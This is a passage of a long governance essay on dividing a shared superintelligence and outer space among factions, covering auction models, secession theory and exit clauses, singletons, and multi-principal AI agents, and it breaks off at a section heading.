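The simplest version of the model contains three kinds of powerholder. Easygoers want a pleasant life in the Milky Way and don't mind much what happens elsewhere. Bodhisattvas (the Buddhist term for people who put off their own release from suffering to help others) want to fill as much of the universe as they can with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals also want as much space as they can get, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or a universe that humans leave untouched. When space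 goes to auction, the easygoers bid up the price of the nearby parts, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide the cheap remainder. If they are equally rich, the fraction of the possible value that the future achieves is

B / (B + R)

where B is the number of bodhisattvas and R the number of rivals. The model assumes that the bodhisattvas are right about what is valuable.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and equally many are rivals. A small group will probably contain neither, so the distant galaxies will do little good for anyone. Each additional person is another chance to include a bodhisattva. Once the group is large enough to contain several of both, adding more people makes an even split more certain but doesn't increase the average good done.

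| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Average fraction of possible value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

The answer therefore depends on how rare bodhisattvas are, and Forethought's guesses range from one person in four to one in a million. It also depends on the share of rivals, because a few bodhisattvas add little if rivals make up more than a tenth of powerholders. Powerholders may also think better about their values if some of them champion unusual ones, and a group of about 10,000 gets most of this benefit. Larger groups are more likely to fund goods that everybody values a little, though this benefit levels off at about a million people. But if one person could destroy everything, a larger group would be more likely to include somebody who wanted to. In the simple model, this danger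 would outweigh the gains beyond about 10,000 people.

The model also assumes that powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do, but members of a small group that seized power together would be more alike. Forethought's best guess is that the true optimum lies above the range, because the model leaves out considerations such as the unfairness of concentrated power. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the estimate is mostly useful for ruling out very small numbers.

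Dividing territory among a handful of blocs seems to have a drawback. If five governments each ran a territory by majority vote, easygoers would probably win all five votes, and the distant galaxies might go to waste. In the model, a government that passed its share on to its citizens would do better, because the few with plans for distant galaxies could buy them from neighbours who had no use for them.

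### Moving between territories

Factions can have separate territories and still let people move between them. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the freedom to move the basis of his account of utopia in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine that anyone can create a world and populate it, and that anyone in that world can leave and create another. A world lasts only if none of its inhabitants would rather live in another one they could create. A tyrant's subjects soon leave, and a community that exploits a talented member loses that person to one with a better offer. Since people want different things, Nozick expects many communities, some strict and some permissive, within a framework that lets anyone leave.

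Alexander's essay "Archipelago" (2014) tells a similar story about islands. People who agree with each other settle an island and live by their own rules, while a central government keeps the islands from harming each other and protects each individual's right to leave. This right would matter most to people who disagreed with their own faction, since an agreement among the leaders would do nothing for them.

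Superintelligence could make moving easier than ever, since AI advisers could tell people what life is like elsewhere and help them settle in. But some people would still be unable to leave. Nozick recognised that children were a difficulty, and thought somebody would have to make sure they knew about the alternatives. Every territory might refuse to admit some people. A person who existed as software could leave only if whoever ran the computer released the file.

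Two of the schemes would also keep people from knowing that there was anywhere else to go. Yampolskiy thinks that people in simulated worlds should probably forget that they are in one, to spare them the feeling that nothing is real, but they could then hardly ask to leave. *Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls that stop news of the outer shells from reaching the inner ones, because ordinary life might feel trivial to people who knew about the outer shells. The essay admits that this is unfair to the people inside, who would have worse lives than those further out. It proposes compensating them by moving them outward when they die, if they would endorse the move on reflection.

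AI 2040's rules against slavery and torture don't include a right to leave, although a participant in the discussion of the plan suggests adding one. Another participant points out that a formal right might not be enough, because religious believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others might copy them to show their own loyalty. Few people would then ever want to use the right.

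### An inequality that might never end

If people can sell their claims, those who are rich when the division happens could buy much more of the universe than everybody else and keep it forever. AI 2040's epilogue treats this as tolerable, since even the poorest would be rich by the standards of 2026. Critics of the plan reply that the rich would gain more than luxuries. A mansion twice as large is hardly any better, but a thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one and could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. If ordinary people came to think of distant space as extra years of life, the near-far trade would also appeal to them much less.

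Russia tried something similar in the 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. To prevent this, the factions could forbid people to sell their share of space, as many countries forbid the sale of organs. A complete ban would protect people from bad sales, but it would also prevent the near-far trade, which is the main reason to expect territorial division to satisfy nearly everybody. Perhaps the factions could ban only sales for money and let people exchange space for other space.

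Another remedy is to allocate only the first 1,000 light-years at first, and let some later competition or civic process assign each further shell. This would leave most of the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across, for later generations. People might copy themselves to claim more, so the rules would have to count a person and all their copies as one owner.

Perhaps most people wouldn't sell. A participant in the discussion of AI 2040 argues that equal tickets would put so much wealth on the market that buyers on Earth couldn't afford to buy out more than a small minority. *On Owning Galaxies* considers it unimaginative to expect today's shareholdings to turn into ownership of moons and galaxies.

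Expecting a permanent division could cause harm before it happened. AI Futures Project accepts that if people expected shares to follow bargaining power, they would spend the intelligence explosion competing for advantage when they should be cooperating to reduce its dangers. Equal tickets would remove some of that incentive. But if people could buy and sell tickets, anyone who wanted more galaxies would still have a reason to get rich beforehand.

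### Deals that bind descendants

The people who divided space would be deciding for descendants billions of years in the future, who might think their ancestors had made a terrible deal. Supporters of AI 2040's approach expect beliefs to drift, and one of them would be surprised if dogmatic settlers kept their dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. History so far supports this, but no past sect had a superintelligence to keep its members faithful.

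Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends making major new institutions explicitly temporary, so that they end unless renewed. Its example is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join because the terms were temporary. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later.

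A division of space would be harder to reopen. The occupants of a galaxy could refuse to give it up, and nobody could recall probes that were already travelling at nearly the speed of light. *Stratified Utopia* considers giving everything to ordinary values for a million years and then to expansive ones. The essay rejects the idea, partly because somebody's descendants would be living there when the million years ended. Renewal clauses would work best for regions that nobody had reached yet, which is another reason to divide space in stages.

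### The line drawn at Tordesillas

In June 1494, 15 months after Columbus returned from his first voyage, envoys from Spain and Portugal met at Tordesillas in Spain to divide a world that their countries had mostly not seen. They agreed on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain would have the new lands west of the line and Portugal those east of it, and nobody consulted the people who lived there. The treaty provided for a joint expedition to mark the line, but the expedition never sailed, and navigators could not yet measure longitude well enough to find the line at sea.

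In 1500 a Portuguese fleet landed in Brazil, part of which turned out to be on Portugal's side of the treaty line. In 1521 the survivors of Magellan's expedition, sailing west for Spain, reached the Moluccas, the islands that produced the world's cloves. Both countries claimed them, because the treaty did not say where the line ran on the far side of the globe. Experts from the two countries met in 1524 but failed to agree. Five years later Portugal paid 350,000 ducats for Spain's claim. Later measurements showed that the islands were on Portugal's side.

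Factions dividing space now would know even less about what they were dividing. The figure of 20 billion galaxies assumes that there are no alien civilisations. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which humanity eventually meets expanding alien civilisations and ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the low end, 80,000 people would share each galaxy. The factions also don't know which resources will matter most to a mature technology, or what they themselves will want after a century of advice from superintelligences. Partly for such reasons, Forethought suggests that it may be better to delay settlement until technology is close to its limits.

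But waiting has a drawback, because people can be easier to satisfy when they don't know which share is worth more. In 1494 neither crown knew which side of the line was more valuable. Factions that waited for a full survey would know which borders favoured them, and one of them might have become much stronger in the meantime. They could try agreeing on percentages early and drawing the borders later. A faction would then know that it would get, say, 40% of whatever the survey found, but not which 40%. Somebody would still have to assign the regions after the survey, and by then the strongest faction might no longer feel bound by the percentages.

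## Letting a faction leave with its share

Agreed percentages do little to protect a faction once a stronger one stops honouring them. An exit right would let the weaker faction respond on its own by leaving with its share of the machine.

Philosophers and economists have long argued about whether regions of a country have a similar right. *Secession, Group Rights and the Grounds of Political Obligation* explains how the philosopher Allen Buchanan distinguishes secession from emigration and revolution. Revolutionaries want to overthrow the government, and emigrants only want to be allowed to leave. Secessionists want to stay where they are and remove that land from the government's authority. A country that recalled its staff from a joint AI project would be emigrating, but if it also took 15% of the chips, it would be seceding.

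In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers may take complaints more seriously if the people complaining could leave. But if leaving is too easy, those who care most may go first. Hirschman thought Nigeria's railways stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had switched to lorries. Likewise, if the faction most worried about biological weapons left a joint project, it would lose its vote on what the others did with the rest of the machine.

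### With a grievance or without one

Allen Buchanan thinks a group may secede without the government's consent only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as large-scale violations of human rights or the unjust seizure of its territory. He later added persistent breaches of a self-government agreement to these grounds. On this view, a faction could leave if the operator kept withholding its quota, but not because it had lost a vote. A majority that committed no such injustice could therefore refuse to divide the machine.

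The philosopher Christopher Wellman defends a broader right in *A Theory of Secession* (2005). He argues that a group may secede without a grievance, as long as both it and the country it leaves could still do what justifies having a state, such as protecting people's rights. For a superintelligence, the equivalent condition might be that both sides could keep the weights secret and control their copies of the system.

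Somebody would have to judge whether a departing faction met either test. Factions that cannot agree on what the system should value are unlikely to agree on what counts as an injustice. Wellman's test is easier to apply because inspectors can examine guards and data centres, but a majority that wanted to stop a faction from leaving could always call that faction's security inadequate.

Allen Buchanan also recommends looking for new ways to divide authority within a state before breaking it up. Quotas and subject areas are ways to divide authority over a shared machine, so it might be reasonable to require a faction to try them before it can leave.

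### What the majority has to offer

The economist James Buchanan and his colleague Roger Faith made a different case for secession in 1987. They argued that the possibility of secession limits how much a majority can take from a minority, because the minority can leave once it would do better on its own.

Suppose two factions produce 100 units of value a year together, but alone the larger would produce 50 and the smaller 30. The larger faction proposes how to divide the 100. If the smaller one can't leave, it can only accept or obstruct the project, and obstructing would leave it with 10. The larger faction can therefore offer it 10 and keep 90. If the smaller faction can leave freely, the larger one has to offer at least 30. A leaving charge of 10 a year would lower that minimum to 20.

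The larger faction has a limit too, since it would have 50 on its own. With free exit, both sides do at least as well together as apart if the smaller one gets anything from 30 to 50. If the larger faction collected the leaving charge, that range would become 20 to 40. A single payment of 10 would matter much less over time, since spreading it over ten years would lower the minimum by only 1 a year.

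Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, study a version in which the weaker side sometimes gets to make the proposal. Each period, one side proposes a division. The other can accept it, cause a deadlock or, if the constitution allows, leave for good. The sides would produce π₁ and π₂ apart, and K times the sum of these together. A deadlock costs each side c. Compared with a deadlock, an agreement therefore gains the two sides

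T = (K − 1)(π₁ + π₂) + 2c

In the example, K is 1.25 and c is 20, so T is 60. If the stronger side makes the proposal with probability p, the weaker side gains by joining a union without an exit right only if

p ≤ 1 − c/T

which is two thirds here. If members can leave at a one-off cost of s, the limit rises to

p = (T − c)/(T − c + s)

When s is 10, that figure is 80%. Between 67% and 80%, both factions would gain from a union, but the weaker one would refuse to join unless it could leave again.

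Neither side leaves in the model, because the stronger side improves its offer just enough to keep the weaker side in. If power is more evenly balanced, the exit right makes no difference, because the weaker side expects to make the proposals often enough that it would rather accept a bad year than leave.

These results depend on knowing accurately what each side would have alone. Rota Graziosi (2003), in *The theory of 'Internal Exit'*, corrected James Buchanan and Faith, who had left out how separation changes markets and therefore people's incomes. A faction that expected 30 might get 20 if its chip suppliers sided with the majority.

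A faction also has to be able to use its right to leave. Leventoglu and colleagues warn that other members might block an exit, or that their affairs might become too entangled for anyone to leave. Burma's 1947 constitution gave two minority states, Shan and Kayah, a right to secede after ten years. In 1962 the army seized power, partly because it saw the minorities' demands for federalism as a plan to break up the country, and the next constitution dropped the right.

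### Threats to leave

The same example shows a drawback of exit rights. If the smaller faction leaves, total output drops from 100 to 80, and the larger faction is worse off unless the smaller one was already getting 50. The smaller faction can therefore threaten to leave over any decision, from the date of the next training run to the choice of a head of security, and demand up to the amount the larger faction would lose.

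In *Constitutionalism and Secession*, Sunstein (1991) argued against writing a right to secede into a constitution. He thought it would invite "blackmail, strategic behavior, and exploitation", discourage compromise and make everyday decisions far more contentious. He argued that drafters should instead commit to staying together, and protect minorities through federalism, individual rights, and courts that can overrule the government. But he allowed that a right to secede might be more sensible for the European Community, because it would encourage countries to join. An AI project owned by several governments would resemble the European Community more than a single country.

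The philosophers Daniel Weinstock and Wayne Norman have replied that groups threaten to leave whether or not the law lets them. A secession clause can at least discourage bluffing by requiring a clear question, a large majority and a waiting period. Politicians who know they can't win two thirds of the vote have less reason to build a career on secession. Norman gives the example of Italy's Northern League, which threatened to secede without any legal right to do so. Many of its supporters didn't want independence and were mainly trying to reduce the north's subsidies to the south.

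A threat to leave also works only if people believe it. In the example, a minority that already gets more than 30 would lose by leaving, so the majority can ignore its threat. But the majority can't be sure how much the minority values independence, and if it ignores a threat that turns out to be real, the project will break up.

The historical evidence partly supports both sides. In *From Catalonia to California*, Ginsburg and Versteeg (2019) combined their data on constitutions with another scholar's records of regions and colonies that might have become independent between 1900 and 2001. Where the constitution allowed secession, about 2.4% of these territories became independent in a given year, compared with 0.7% where it didn't mention secession and none where it explicitly banned it. After adjusting for other differences, they found that secession was more than seven times as likely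 under constitutions that allowed it.

But these breakups were less violent. Conflicts over secession were most violent where the constitution didn't mention leaving or only implied a ban, perhaps because separatist movements had time to grow before a government or court told them they couldn't leave. Ginsburg and Versteeg don't claim that the clauses caused these differences, since countries already at risk of breaking up are more likely to write rules about it. If the pattern holds for a superintelligence, a clear right to leave would make a breakup more likely and a fight over it less likely.

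By their account, a region strong enough to leave today doesn't need an exit clause, so the regions that ask for one are weak now and expect to be stronger later. The centre can guess this and will demand large concessions in return, which is why such clauses are rare. This suggests that factions should negotiate an exit right before any of them knows who will want to use it, when they might find it easier to agree.

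### Brussels, Quebec and Nevis

Article 50 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* lets any member state leave without giving a reason. The state notifies the other governments and negotiates terms with them. If they haven't agreed after two years, it leaves without terms, unless everyone agrees to an extension. The departing state takes no part in the others' discussions about its exit. To return, it has to apply like any new member.

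*A Very European Way Out* (Ganderson, Donati and colleagues, 2024) traced the EU's exit clause to a convention on the EU's future in 2002 and 2003. Andrew Duff, a British supporter of a federal Europe, wanted departing states to agree terms with the EU. A French delegate, Alain Lamassoure, wanted "strict and deterrent conditions", but thought a way out would answer people who called the EU a prison. The British government's representative, Peter Hain, insisted that no state needed permission to leave. The final version requires no permission but gives the EU most of the control over the process. *Enlargement and exit* (Huysmans, 2019) found that eastern European countries about to join wanted the clause as protection against later policy changes.

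Article 50 made it easier for a member to leave the EU peacefully, but harder to leave on favourable terms. The United Kingdom gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020, after three extensions of the negotiating deadline. The deadline put more pressure on Britain than on the EU, because leaving without a deal would have disrupted a larger share of Britain's trade than of the EU's. Ganderson and colleagues found no evidence that Article 50 had encouraged the British to leave.

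In 1998, three years after Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the province could not secede unilaterally. The constitution did not mention secession, but the judges decided that if a clear majority voted for it on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate. This made it easier for a province to start talks, but harder to declare independence after a narrow win. The judges did not define a clear majority or say what would happen if the talks failed. In 2000 the federal parliament made the House of Commons responsible for judging whether the question and the majority were clear, and Quebec passed a law stating that 50% plus one vote was enough.

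Nevis, the smaller island in the Caribbean federation of Saint Kitts and Nevis, can leave without the federal parliament's consent if two thirds of its own assembly and two thirds of its voters agree. According to *Constitutional Right to Secede and Constitutional Reform* (Bossacoma, 2020), the islanders must also receive a draft constitution for an independent Nevis before they vote. In the 1998 referendum, 61.7% voted to leave, five percentage points too few. The rule meant Nevis didn't have to bargain for permission to leave, but it also kept the island in a federation that most of its voters wanted to leave.

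### What the clause would have to settle

An exit clause for a superintelligence would first have to specify who may use it. If four governments form a faction, the right could belong to each of them or only to all four together. Article 50 leaves this kind of question to each state's own constitution, but British ministers still had to go to court in 2016 over whether they could give notice without Parliament's approval, and they lost. The factions would also have to decide whether the largest of them could leave. If the United States could leave Forethought's joint project and take the half of the data centres that it hosted, its threat to leave would be at least as strong as any minority's.

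The members then need to choose a basis for computing shares, such as votes, money paid in, population or chips hosted. A country with cheap electricity might have 2% of the votes and 20% of the data centres, so the choice could change its share tenfold.

The date of the count matters just as much. Suppose a faction is entitled to 40% and has to give two years' notice. If compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2026, the machine will be almost seven times as large when the faction leaves. If its share is 40% of the chips counted when it gave notice, it will leave with only 6% of the machine. Counting the chips on the day of departure would fix this, but the others could then put their new chips in a separate company that the clause didn't cover.

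A shorter notice period would reduce these problems but leave less time to move hardware safely or persuade the faction to stay. The members could allow a cooling-off period in which the faction may withdraw its notice. The EU's highest court decided in 2018 that Britain could withdraw its notice to leave the EU without the other states' consent. If a faction could withdraw repeatedly, giving notice would become a low-risk way to bargain, so the members might allow withdrawal only once every few years.

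Both sides would also want the superintelligence's help in negotiating the separation, and each would be asking the same system how to get the better of the other. They would need separate copies with equal compute, sealed so that neither side could read the other's work.

The hardest term to agree on would be what the leaver takes.

| What the leaver takes | What it can do at once | Main weakness |
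|---|---|---|
| Continued service | Run its usual number of copies on the shared machine | The others can cut it off |
| Chips alone | Run any model it can build or buy | It could be far behind for months or years |
| Chips and an older model's weights | Run a weaker superintelligence | The others keep their lead |
| Chips and the current weights | Run its full share independently | Nobody can take the weights back |

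This choice determines how much protection the exit right gives. The figure of 30 in the example depends on the smaller faction being able to run a good system on its own. If it got only a service that the others could cancel, it might expect less than the 10 it could get by staying and obstructing, and the right would then be worthless to it.

A departing faction would probably have to accept safety duties along with its share. It might have to guard the weights to an agreed standard, admit inspectors, refrain from publishing or selling the weights, and follow the joint project's ban on designing weapons. Inspectors could check its security before the handover, but if the other factions chose the inspectors, they could block an exit by withholding approval indefinitely. A deadline would prevent that, but the weights might then go to a faction that couldn't protect them.

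After the handover, the other factions could penalise a breach only through things they still controlled. They might keep a tenth of the leaver's chips for five years as a deposit, or make its supply of new chips depend on good conduct. Tushnet (2025), in *E Uno Plures*, points out that countries negotiating a separation can borrow terms from existing treaties. The factions could do the same for much of the rest of their agreement, including trade and liability, but no standard treaty covers custody of a superintelligence.

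The members would also have to set the charge for leaving. Huysmans and Crombez (2019), in *Making exit costly but efficient*, show that a charge that varies with circumstances can make a member consider what the others would lose if it left. If the larger faction would lose 10, a charge of 10 means the smaller one leaves only when it gains more than 10. But the larger faction has a strong incentive to exaggerate its loss. A charge fixed in advance avoids that dispute, although it will sometimes keep a faction in when everyone would be better off apart. Ginsburg and Versteeg suggest a high fixed charge, such as a share of the accumulated debts, to discourage bluffing.

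### When leaving costs almost nothing

A region that becomes independent usually needs years to build ministries, an army and perhaps a currency. A faction that left with chips and a copy of the weights would have a working superintelligence from the first day, and could ask it to design and run whatever institutions the faction lacked. Running fewer copies of the system would slow the faction mainly on large projects.

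When factions lose little by separating, a right to leave protects minorities well but gives the factions little reason to stay together. Suppose the two factions would still produce 50 and 30 apart, but only 84 together. Any division that both preferred to separation would give the smaller faction between 30 and 34. With only 4 units to gain from staying together, a fairly small quarrel could make leaving worthwhile. In Leventoglu and colleagues' model, if both sides care about future years nearly as much as the present one, an exit right would begin to affect the division once the larger faction made about 55% of the proposals, compared with 67% when joint output was 100.

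The members could make staying more valuable by sharing new discoveries and improved versions of the model only among themselves. But the more a faction would lose by leaving, the weaker its threat to leave becomes. If it would lose too much, the majority could exploit the minority almost as easily as if there were no exit right.

A faction could also leave illegally, by copying the weights in secret and announcing its departure afterwards. A minority might be tempted to do this if the legal exit gave it only chips, or took two years. The extra copy that the remaining members had hoped to avoid would then exist, and the faction holding it would have none of the safety duties. The other members therefore have a reason to offer reasonable terms even to a faction they would prefer to keep.

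### Factions within factions

Abraham Lincoln argued in his first inaugural address in 1861 that if a minority secedes whenever it is outvoted, a minority of its own will later secede from it. A faction that left a joint AI project because it wanted stricter safety rules could soon divide over how strict they should be. Each departing group would also need its own copy of the weights.

The table shows what would happen if every group repeatedly split into two equal halves. It assumes that each holder of the weights has an independent 5% risk of theft each year, and that guarding one copy uses 2% of the original machine's capacity.

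| Separate holders | Share of each | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Capacity left after guarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 98% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 96% |
| 4 | 25% | 19% | 92% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 34% | 84% |
| 16 | 6.25% | 56% | 68% |
| 32 | 3.1% | 81% | 36% |

The real risk would probably grow faster, because small holders would be tempted to spend less on guards. A theft would also harm everyone else, so groups deciding whether to split would not bear all the harm that could result from their decision.

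The exit clause needs a rule to stop the machine from being split indefinitely. The members could bar anyone from leaving with less than, say, 10% of the original machine, which would limit the number of holders to ten. They could instead give only the founding factions the right to leave, raise the charge for leaving with each split, or require a wait between splits. A smaller group that couldn't leave could still have a quota inside its faction's system.

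Any of these rules would give later minorities less protection than the first one had. The factions could partly compensate by letting dissenters choose sides when the split happens. A 1990 Soviet law on secession allowed territories inside a departing republic to vote to stay in the Soviet Union. It also required a two-thirds vote of residents for secession, imposed a transition of up to five years, and banned another referendum for ten years after a failed one. No republic left under this law. Bossacoma notes that separatists who face impossible legal requirements appeal to the morality of their cause and to facts on the ground.

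Switzerland managed a series of splits more successfully. In 1974 the Jura region voted to leave the canton of Bern. The following year its southern districts voted to stay with Bern, and then towns and villages along the new border chose between the two. The process stopped there, since no street or household could hold its own vote. Even so, the town of Moutier, which chose Bern in 1975, voted in 2021 to change sides and joined Jura in 2026. Changing sides would be more dangerous with a superintelligence, because if a group moved between factions after receiving the weights, its old faction could never be sure that it had deleted every copy.

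## The case for keeping the system undivided

Factions that stay together can still separate later, but they can't reliably undo a split once each has the weights. A cautious person might therefore keep the system whole just to keep the choice open. The strongest opponents of division think separate superintelligences would be dangerous and wasteful even if every faction got a fair share.

### One decision-maker at the top

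In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can stop any threat to its supremacy, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxes and who gets which territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine.

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to. Independent powers arm themselves because their rivals do, which is expensive even if nobody ever fights. They may race each other into space, or one of them may get far enough ahead to take what it likes from the rest. Over longer periods, competition favours the people or machines that are best at competing, and their lives may not be worth living.

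Superintelligence could make such failures much worse. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine that it discovers a technology that could destroy humanity and is cheap and easy to build once invented. If one body commands the only superintelligence, only that body has to keep the design secret and refrain from using it. If five factions have separate systems, each could make the discovery independently, and all five would have to show the same restraint. For such reasons, the paper suggests it might be better to favour paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency.

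The computer scientist Bill Hibbard reached a similar view in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), although he describes his political instincts as somewhat libertarian. His proposed design is "collectivist and intrusive" because one system would know everybody well enough to predict what they would value. He accepted this because a libertarian approach would set AI systems competing with each other, which might endanger humans, and safety constraints on the competitors might be hard to enforce. He gives the example of financial trading, where one trader's gain is usually another's loss. When many traders use AI, the pressure to win makes them less likely to worry about the ethics of their systems.

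A faction with its own superintelligence would face the same pressure over safety. If testing a new model properly takes six months, a faction that skips the tests gets the model six months before a rival that runs them. Any faction that does test has to trust its rival to do the same. The owners of a single machine might argue about how long to test, but none of them could get ahead of the others by cutting the tests short.

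Refusing to divide a shared machine wouldn't be enough to prevent this rivalry. Critch's warning about competing machines applies whenever the terms of sharing are unattractive or too complicated to negotiate. Supporters of an undivided system therefore have to offer each faction something better than it could get alone.

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can contain many independent groups with different aims, as a liberal democracy does, and it could go almost unnoticed, enforcing only a few background rules. A machine shared by quotas could be part of one, and so could a set of territories under a common enforcer. His argument counts most strongly against full separation and against exit rights that let a faction leave with the weights.

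### Giving more weight to whoever was right

Undivided systems could also exploit disagreements about facts. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study an agent that serves several principals and follows a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi had shown that if the principals share the same beliefs, such an agent maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights never change. Critch and Russell proved that this fails when the principals' beliefs differ. An efficient agent then has to do two things. It judges how well an action would serve each principal by that principal's own beliefs, and it adjusts the weights as evidence comes in:

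new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the principal gave to what the agent has observed

Suppose two factions start with equal weights and disagree about whether a probe will find life on Europa. The optimists put the chance at 80% and the sceptics at 20%. The probe finds life. Each faction's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave to that result, which leaves the optimists with 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the sceptics with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the probe had found nothing, the sceptics would have had 0.8 and the optimists 0.2. If the factions made the same forecasts for a second probe and it also found life, the optimists' weight would rise to about 0.94, while finding nothing would return both factions to 0.5.

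Both factions might accept this rule because each expects to win. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot has to divide a cake whose colour nobody has seen. Alice is 90% sure it is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. An even split gives each of them 20, but if the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

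No robot with fixed weights can match this. If Alice's weight is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake. If it is above two thirds, Alice gets the whole cake. In between, the robot cuts the cake in half. At exactly one third or two thirds, it can choose between two of these options. Whatever the fixed weight, at least one of Alice and Bob expects less than 27.

Permanent quotas have the same limitation, because they give each faction half the capacity whatever the probe finds. The table shows what the Europa disagreement would be worth to two factions dividing a machine's capacity. The last column gives the guaranteed share that each faction, before the probe arrives, would consider as good as the efficient agreement, compared with the 50% it would have under permanent quotas.

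| How the factions value capacity | Share of the faction that was right | Share of the faction that was wrong | Equivalent guaranteed share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| As the square root of the amount | 94% | 6% | 68% |
| As the logarithm (every doubling counts equally) | 80% | 20% | 61% |

These gains exist only in the factions' expectations. The machine is no larger than before, and after the probe reports, one side will have less than half of it. The economists Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler argued in 2014 that a trade like this shouldn't count as an improvement unless a single set of beliefs would make it attractive to everybody. The Europa agreement fails their test if the factions value capacity in proportion to its amount. Anyone who thinks life is more likely than not should expect the sceptics to lose from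 it, and anyone who thinks it less likely should expect the optimists to lose.

A superintelligence might also leave the factions with less to bet on. In Critch and Russell's model, the weights of principals who share beliefs never change. Two factions that trusted the same machine's forecasts would agree about most things, and their remaining disagreements might be about questions that no observation could settle, such as whether a simulated mind is conscious.

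### Could separate owners make the same bet?

If each faction owned half the chips, they could bet on a single event that everyone can observe. For example, they could agree that whoever was wrong about Europa would hand over some of their chips. In the square-root case, the loser's share would fall from 50% of the chips to 6%.

It is hard to make the loser of a bet hand over what it owes. Critch and Russell point out that the benefits depend on the principals remaining willing to uphold the agreement after its bets are settled. In a shared machine, the operator only has to start following the new weights. A losing faction with its own machine would have to surrender chips that it could use to resist. A contract also covers only the events its drafters thought of, whereas the efficient agent adjusts the weights after everything it observes.

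Distance makes contracts harder still. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run blissful minds for Andy, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From far away, it is hard to tell which kind of mind a computer is running. Even if Earl finds out that Andy is cheating, the news takes two million years to reach him, and Andy benefits from Earl's side of the deal in the meantime.

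A joint system could also lose these gains if its members could leave with a fixed share. The sceptics, reduced to a weight of 0.2, would be better off leaving with half the chips. The optimists would foresee this and might never agree to the bet. An exit clause could instead set the leaver's share equal to its current weight, but a faction that had made several bad forecasts would then leave with almost nothing. The factions would have to choose between the gains from betting and the protection of a guaranteed exit.

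### Harms that cross the border

Some of what a faction does in its own territory affects everyone else. Forethought lists three harms that a single star system could do to all the others, even if defence were so easy that conquest was impossible.

The first risk is reckless expansion. If settlers can keep whatever they reach first, they have a reason to burn up stars to launch more probes and push them closer to the speed of light. The race could waste resources that might have been put to better use, and it would favour cultures that care only about acquiring more. Forethought is unsure how much energy anyone could harvest and burn so quickly, so the waste might be small. The race comes from leaving space unallocated or borders unenforced, so a good partition could help by removing the reward for reaching a region first.

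Physical disasters are harder to contain. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists self-replicating machines, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself) and vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, a region of space drops into a lower-energy state with different laws of physics, and the change spreads outward at nearly the speed of light. Chemistry would be impossible inside that region, and nobody outside would have useful warning. In a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone guesses that at least half of the dangers on this scale are still undiscovered.

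Stone's argument depends on large numbers of independent actors. Suppose 100,000 star systems govern themselves, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per century of starting such a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 10% in a century and 63% in a thousand years. With only five independent governments, each with the same risk, the chance over a thousand years would be 0.005%. Division among a few factions therefore adds little of this danger, as long as each can control its own settlers. Dividing space among billions of owners, or letting every group secede, would add a great deal.

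The physics may also be less alarming. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on vacuum decay, gives a probability of around 90% that our universe could decay this way, but concludes that even a galaxy-spanning civilisation probably couldn't trigger the decay on purpose. That would remove the most frightening item on Stone's list, but it wouldn't rule out undiscovered ones. On Earth, a cheap weapon of the kind Bostrom and colleagues describe would be dangerous even with only two factions.

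Finally, a faction could create suffering on a scale far beyond today's factory farms, perhaps in simulated minds, and the defences that protected its territory from conquest would also keep rescuers out. Even a faction that wasn't cruel might do this under competitive pressure. Bostrom and colleagues worry that places with laws against mistreating digital workers would lose business to places without them, until the protections gradually disappeared. Other factions could refuse to trade with the worst offenders, but a territory with its own superintelligence and energy might not need to trade.

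A partition would therefore need universal rules, such as AI 2040's bans on slavery and torture, and someone to enforce them. Forethought argues that punishment from another galaxy would come far too late, so it wants the AI sent with each colony to have enough power to overrule the inhabitants. The factions would then have separate territories under a single authority, which is close to what Bostrom means by a singleton.

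### What everybody wants and nobody pays for

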